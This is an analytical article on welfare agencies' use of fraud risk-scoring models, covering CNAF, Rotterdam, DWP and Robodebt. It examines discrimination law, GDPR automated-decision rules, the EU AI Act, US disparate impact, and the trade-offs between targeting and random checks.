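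Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan could turn a mismatch into a debt without anyone examining the case, whereas most of the learned models in France, the Netherlands and the UK selected people for an official to check. The agencies decided how much authority to give the software, and an agency could give a learned model the same authority.

Replacing the fixed rules with a learned model could have preserved their mistakes. If Australia had trained a model on Robodebt's records and labelled every debt calculated from averaged income as an overpayment, the model would have learned to rate people with irregular work as high-risk. The Dutch childcare model had a similar weakness because its labels reflected overly strict repayment rules.

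## Which disparities the law allows, and whether prediction is justified

Robodebt was unlawful because it miscalculated what people owed. A model that only selects people for a check does not change anyone's entitlement, so its opponents usually rely on other laws, mainly those on discrimination and data protection. These laws forbid some differences between groups almost outright and allow many others if the agency can justify them.

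### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law is much stricter about direct discrimination than about indirect discrimination. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, an agency can justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An agency can seldom justify treating people worse because of the protected trait itself.

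Accurate statistics don't make direct discrimination lawful. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums only if reliable data showed a difference in risk. A benefits agency that added points to a claimant's score for being a woman would probably be acting unlawfully for the same reason, even if women did have more overpayments.

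EU discrimination law leaves large gaps in its coverage of benefits. Its rules on race and ethnic origin cover social benefits in general. Its rules on sex cover benefits for risks such as illness and unemployment but mostly leave out family benefits, and its rules on age and disability mainly concern employment. National law fills some of the gaps, and the European Convention on Human Rights also helps because its list of protected traits is open-ended.

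Some unfair treatment falls outside all of these rules. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, a model can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected trait. If a model singles out people whose working hours change every week, they may have no claim under discrimination law unless they also share a protected trait such as ethnic origin or sex.

### A model that flags lone parents more often

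French law prohibits discrimination based on family situation, so a model that raises a household's score for lone parenthood itself, as CNAF's did until this year, is open to a claim of direct discrimination. The new model has no variable for lone parenthood, but it has one for whether the claimant and any partner work. CNAF told its working group that 98% of lone parents fall into that variable's "other situations" category, together with single people and some couples. The model uses this category as the baseline for comparing the others, so its odds ratio is 1. The group concluded that the variable does not discriminate directly against lone parents.

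The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the odds ratio. Any category can serve as the baseline, and its ratio will then be 1 by definition. If another category had a ratio of 0.8, the odds for lone parents, whose ratio is 1, would be 25% higher than for that category, other things being equal. The group did find the categories hard to understand and advised CNAF to explain or redraw them.

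The larger question, which is now before the Conseil d'État, is indirect discrimination. A claimant first has to show a disadvantage, and statistics can do this. CNAF's own figures give three possible shares of lone parents among 690,000 checks, the number needed to cover the highest-scoring 5% of households:

| How the agency selects households | Lone parents' share | Lone parents checked |
|---|---|---|
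| At random | 16% | about 110,000 |
| In line with their share of large overpayments | 27% | about 186,000 |
| From the top of the model's list | 43% | about 297,000 |

CNAF then has to justify the difference. Few courts would deny that paying people correctly and recovering public money is a legitimate aim. The model also has to be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim. It probably is, since it seems to find overpayments more often than random checks do. The case for Rotterdam's model would have been weaker, because the city rated it only 50% better than chance.

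Necessity is harder to show, because the agency has to explain why a method that burdens lone parents less would not achieve its aim about as well. Their higher base rate can explain the rise from 16% to 27%, but the further rise to 43% comes from checking the highest scores first. Complicated declarations cause many of the errors, so simpler forms could lower lone parents' base rate and reduce both the overpayments and the disparity. Britain's DWP has also not shown that a less unequal version of its advances model would work worse.

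A measure can be necessary but disproportionate if it does more harm than its aim justifies. In a 2015 Bulgarian case, an electricity company had fixed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district because of tampering there, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the national court to examine whether other methods would work and whether the practice was excessive, given that it stigmatised everyone in the district.

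Stigma is a concern for lone parents too. CNAF's working group feared that publishing lone parents' error rates would revive controversies over a former lone-parent allowance, whose claimants were suspected of hiding a partner or undeclared work. The kind of check should also affect whether a disparity is acceptable. A court could reasonably accept a disparity in letters that ask for a payslip but reject the same disparity in unannounced home visits.

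### When a score counts as a decision

Austria's data protection authority relied on Article 22 of the GDPR against AMAS. The article covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies often reply that an official makes the decision and the score only informs it.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited that reply in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

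The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score almost always led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result therefore depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This reasoning is weaker for a benefits agency that runs its own model, since the agency holds the information and makes the decision. Even so, Austria's supreme administrative court applied the ruling to the employment service's own scores.

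For fraud checks, much depends on whether the decision is the refusal of a benefit or the selection for a check. An official who examines the evidence has usually made the refusal, but the software may have made the selection alone. In DWP's system, every flagged request for an advance goes to an employee. In France, inspectors check nearly all of the highest-scoring 1% of households but far fewer further down the list, so a court might find that the score determines the selection of the first group and only informs the selection of the others. The claimant would also have to show that a check affects people significantly, which is easier to show for a home visit than for a one-day delay.

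A score that counts as a decision can still be lawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, provided the law includes suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. The CJEU said these safeguards must include measures against errors and discriminatory effects, and rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. A parliament also cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR, so these rules may change.

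The ICO, the British data protection regulator, points out in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that following data protection law is not enough to satisfy discrimination law. It adds that the UK's Equality Act protects people from direct and indirect discrimination, whether by humans or automated systems.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The guide describes the European Commission's guidelines on this category, which were still a draft in June 2026.

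An automated benefits system can be classed as high-risk even if a person reviews its output. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible errors or fraud before a case handler decides. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Software that rations home-care hours is also high-risk. A system that only translates applications is exempt, and one that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support falls outside the category.

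But the Act covers only AI. Its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so the Act would largely not apply to a scheme like Robodebt or to DUO's three-variable risk profile for student grants.

The provider of a high-risk system, the body that develops it or has it developed, must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also examine the training and testing data for bias and correct it, according to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024). A public authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. An agency that builds its own model, as CNAF does, is both provider and user. None of these duties includes a maximum ratio between groups, so an agency still has to decide how large a disparity it will accept, and a court may have to decide whether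 discrimination law allows it.

Testing for bias often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally restricts. The original AI Act included an exception for this, but only providers could use it, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains. The 2026 amendments extended it to the bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, they may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access and document their reasons.

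Some of these conditions could hinder good audits. Nobody else may receive the sensitive data, which makes independent testing harder. A national statistics office that already holds the data could still supply group totals, as happened with DUO. The body must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, although the Amsterdam pilot suggests that bias can come back in another form. Article 4a does not oblige users of high-risk systems to look for bias, so an agency that buys a model need not test it on its own residents' data unless another law requires it.

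Agencies can do much useful testing without the exception. Age, sex, nationality and family situation are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so they can test for the disparities found in France and for most of those found in Britain under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act's main duties for benefits systems do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. It explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and that only one had appeared by October. The Act's original text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Discrimination law and the GDPR apply in the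 meantime.

### Intent and effect in the United States

The closest American equivalent to Europe's indirect discrimination is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. Congress wrote this test into employment law, but the test's position in benefits law is much weaker.

The main statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money (Jimenez Jaramillo, 2023, *Modernizing Enforcement of the Civil Rights Act to Mitigate Algorithmic Harm*). It doesn't mention sex, age or family situation. The Supreme Court has read the statute itself as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Federal departments added rules against disparate impact, but in 2001 the court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them,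 so enforcement has since depended on the federal government.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give such enforcement a low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI rules. That December the Department of Justice removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own regulations. People can still bring disparate-impact claims about jobs, because those claims rest on a statute, which an executive order can't repeal. But if a state's fraud model flags a benefits claimant because of a variable that stands in for race, the claimant now has little prospect of federal help.

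Gilman observes that intent is less likely and harder to prove when an algorithm produces the disparity. Showing that an agency measured a disparity and left it in place isn't enough to prove intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for public jobs, although legislators knew that nearly all veterans were men. The court required proof that legislators had chosen the law because it would harm women. The racial gap in tax audits would be hard to challenge for the same reason, and Title VI doesn't apply to the IRS because it is a federal agency.

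Claimants retain a right to fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. A hearing would protect a person whom software has wrongly found ineligible, but Gilman doubts that individual hearings can correct a system that makes the same mistake thousands of times. Claimants may not learn how the software reached its result, and courts may take years to grant a remedy. The right protects people against losing a benefit, so it offers little to someone who objects only to being checked.

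State law sometimes goes further. Illinois lets people sue state and local agencies over methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, national origin or gender, and California has a similar rule for programmes the state runs or funds. An American's protection against a biased benefits model therefore depends heavily on which state they live in.

### Whether agencies should predict at all

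A model can comply with all these laws and still be a bad way to choose whom to investigate. Its defenders argue that if an agency can check only one claim in a hundred, it has to choose which ones. They say a method that finds more errors recovers more public money and investigates fewer innocent people for each error found.

They also compare models with the people the models replace. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, which nobody knew until the city measured it for Smart Check. Tip-offs bring in neighbours' prejudices. An agency can change one variable in a model and rerun it on the same cases, which it can't do with an official's hunch. This is a good argument for using models that agencies test and publish, but not those whose variables they keep secret.

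Gilman, a critic of these systems, cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. Much of it went to organised groups that used stolen identities and filed claims in several states. Fraud of this kind justifies checking identities and looking for bank accounts that appear on several claims, but it is a much weaker reason to rank genuine claimants by their family circumstances.

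The best-known case against comes from Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, whose *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them individually. They argue that such systems tend to fail on their own terms, and they give seven reasons:

1. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
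2. The recorded target often differs from what the agency cares about.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the model later scores.
4. Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
5. Technical corrections cannot remove the differences between groups.
6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings.
7. People change their behaviour once they know what a model rewards.

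Austria's AMAS fits this description well. It predicted future outcomes, was only slightly better than a simple rule for young people in Vienna, and could not show whether a course would help. Models that look for overpayments fit less well, because the error usually exists already and an inspector can confirm it. The fourth reason therefore applies less strongly to them. The second and third still apply, as Rotterdam's vague labels and Amsterdam's failed pilot illustrate.

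Several of the seven reasons also apply to officials, who misjudge people and learn from unrepresentative cases too. But officials don't all make the same mistake. One caseworker may distrust young mothers when a colleague doesn't, whereas a model applies the same error to every claim in the country. A claimant can also ask an official for reasons. Someone flagged by a model can dispute the debt on appeal, but the appeal doesn't undo the investigation.

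Another objection is that even a more accurate risk model would treat people as suspicious because others like them have made mistakes. Someone who has reported every change on time may reasonably resent a home visit prompted by the number and ages of their children. Defenders of these models reply that every method except random selection involves some generalisation, including relying on an inspector's experience.

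### Random checks and their cost

Some campaigners therefore want agencies to choose which claims to check by lottery. CNAF's working group noted that the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean favouring random selection or at least justifying targeting very rigorously. A lottery gives every claimant the same chance of a check, so no group can complain about how claims are selected. It also lets an agency measure error rates without the problem of selective labels.

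The cost is that more checks find nothing. Rotterdam's figures allow a rough comparison, with 21% of random checks and about 32% of the model's selections finding a problem. For 1,000 checks:

| Selection | Problems found | Checks that find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All by the model | 320 | 680 |
| 800 by the model, 200 at random | 298 | 702 |
| All at random | 210 | 790 |

To find 320 problems by lottery, the city would have to make about 1,524 checks. Of these, 1,204 would find nothing, which is 524 more than with the model. The number of needless checks per problem found rises steeply when the problem is rare. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent and a model found fraud 2.9 times as often as chance, using it would lead to about 33 needless checks for each fraud found, compared with 99 for a lottery.

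But a lottery spreads these checks over different people. Of 138,000 households checked using CNAF's model, about 69,000 would be lone parents. Even if a lottery needed twice as many checks to find the same number of overpayments, only about 44,000 of the 276,000 households checked would be lone parents. Their chance of being checked would fall from roughly 3% to 2%, and everyone else's would rise from 0.6% to 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on which matters more, the total number of needless checks or who undergoes them.

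An agency can also combine the two methods. In the Rotterdam example, making a fifth of the checks random would reduce findings by about 22, or 7%. The agency could use the 200 random checks to estimate the overall rate of problems to within about six percentage points, though it would need more random checks to compare small groups.

An agency could also hold a weighted lottery, in which a household with a 30% risk is three times as likely to be drawn as one with a 10% risk. If the risk scores are accurate, each group's share of the checks will match its share of the overpayments. Lone parents in France would make up about 27% of the households checked, well below their present share of those with the highest scores.

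A weighted lottery finds fewer errors than checking the riskiest households first. In a population where half the households have a 10% risk of error and half have 26%, an ordinary lottery finds an error in 18% of checks, a weighted lottery in about 22%, and checks confined to the riskier half in 26%. CNAF does not appear to have tested a weighted lottery on its own data. Until it does, its claim that the present concentration on lone parents is necessary will be hard to assess.

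An agency ought to have a reason to send an inspector to someone's home, and random selection is a poor one. Random selection is much easier to defend for document requests, with home visits reserved for cases where the documents raise a specific doubt. Even after a fair draw, inspectors can treat people unequally, for instance by demanding more proof from some than from others.

### What benefit recipients think

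Governments sometimes justify automation by saying the public will accept a few more mistakes in return for faster service. A team from the Toulouse School of Economics and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Human Development tested this claim in three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises the results.

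Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human administrator's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim. Many would accept a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait. Benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than other people, and many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI were just as fast and accurate.

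People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI. In the British survey, they did so even though the researchers paid participants a bonus for correctly guessing the other group's views. Recipients understood the majority's view better than the majority understood theirs.

An average can hide this division. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. If 40% of recipients and 60% of everyone else accepted an AI system, overall support would be 56%, even though most of the people the system decides about would oppose it.

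Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator increased their trust only slightly. This is awkward for agencies that offer human review as their main safeguard, but the appeal was hypothetical, and a real one that worked might increase trust more.

The surveys covered decisions on claims, not the choice of whom to check, and they did not include random selection as an option. They can't show whether recipients would prefer random selection with more checks to a model with fewer. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council but continued with Smart Check after the council asked it to stop.
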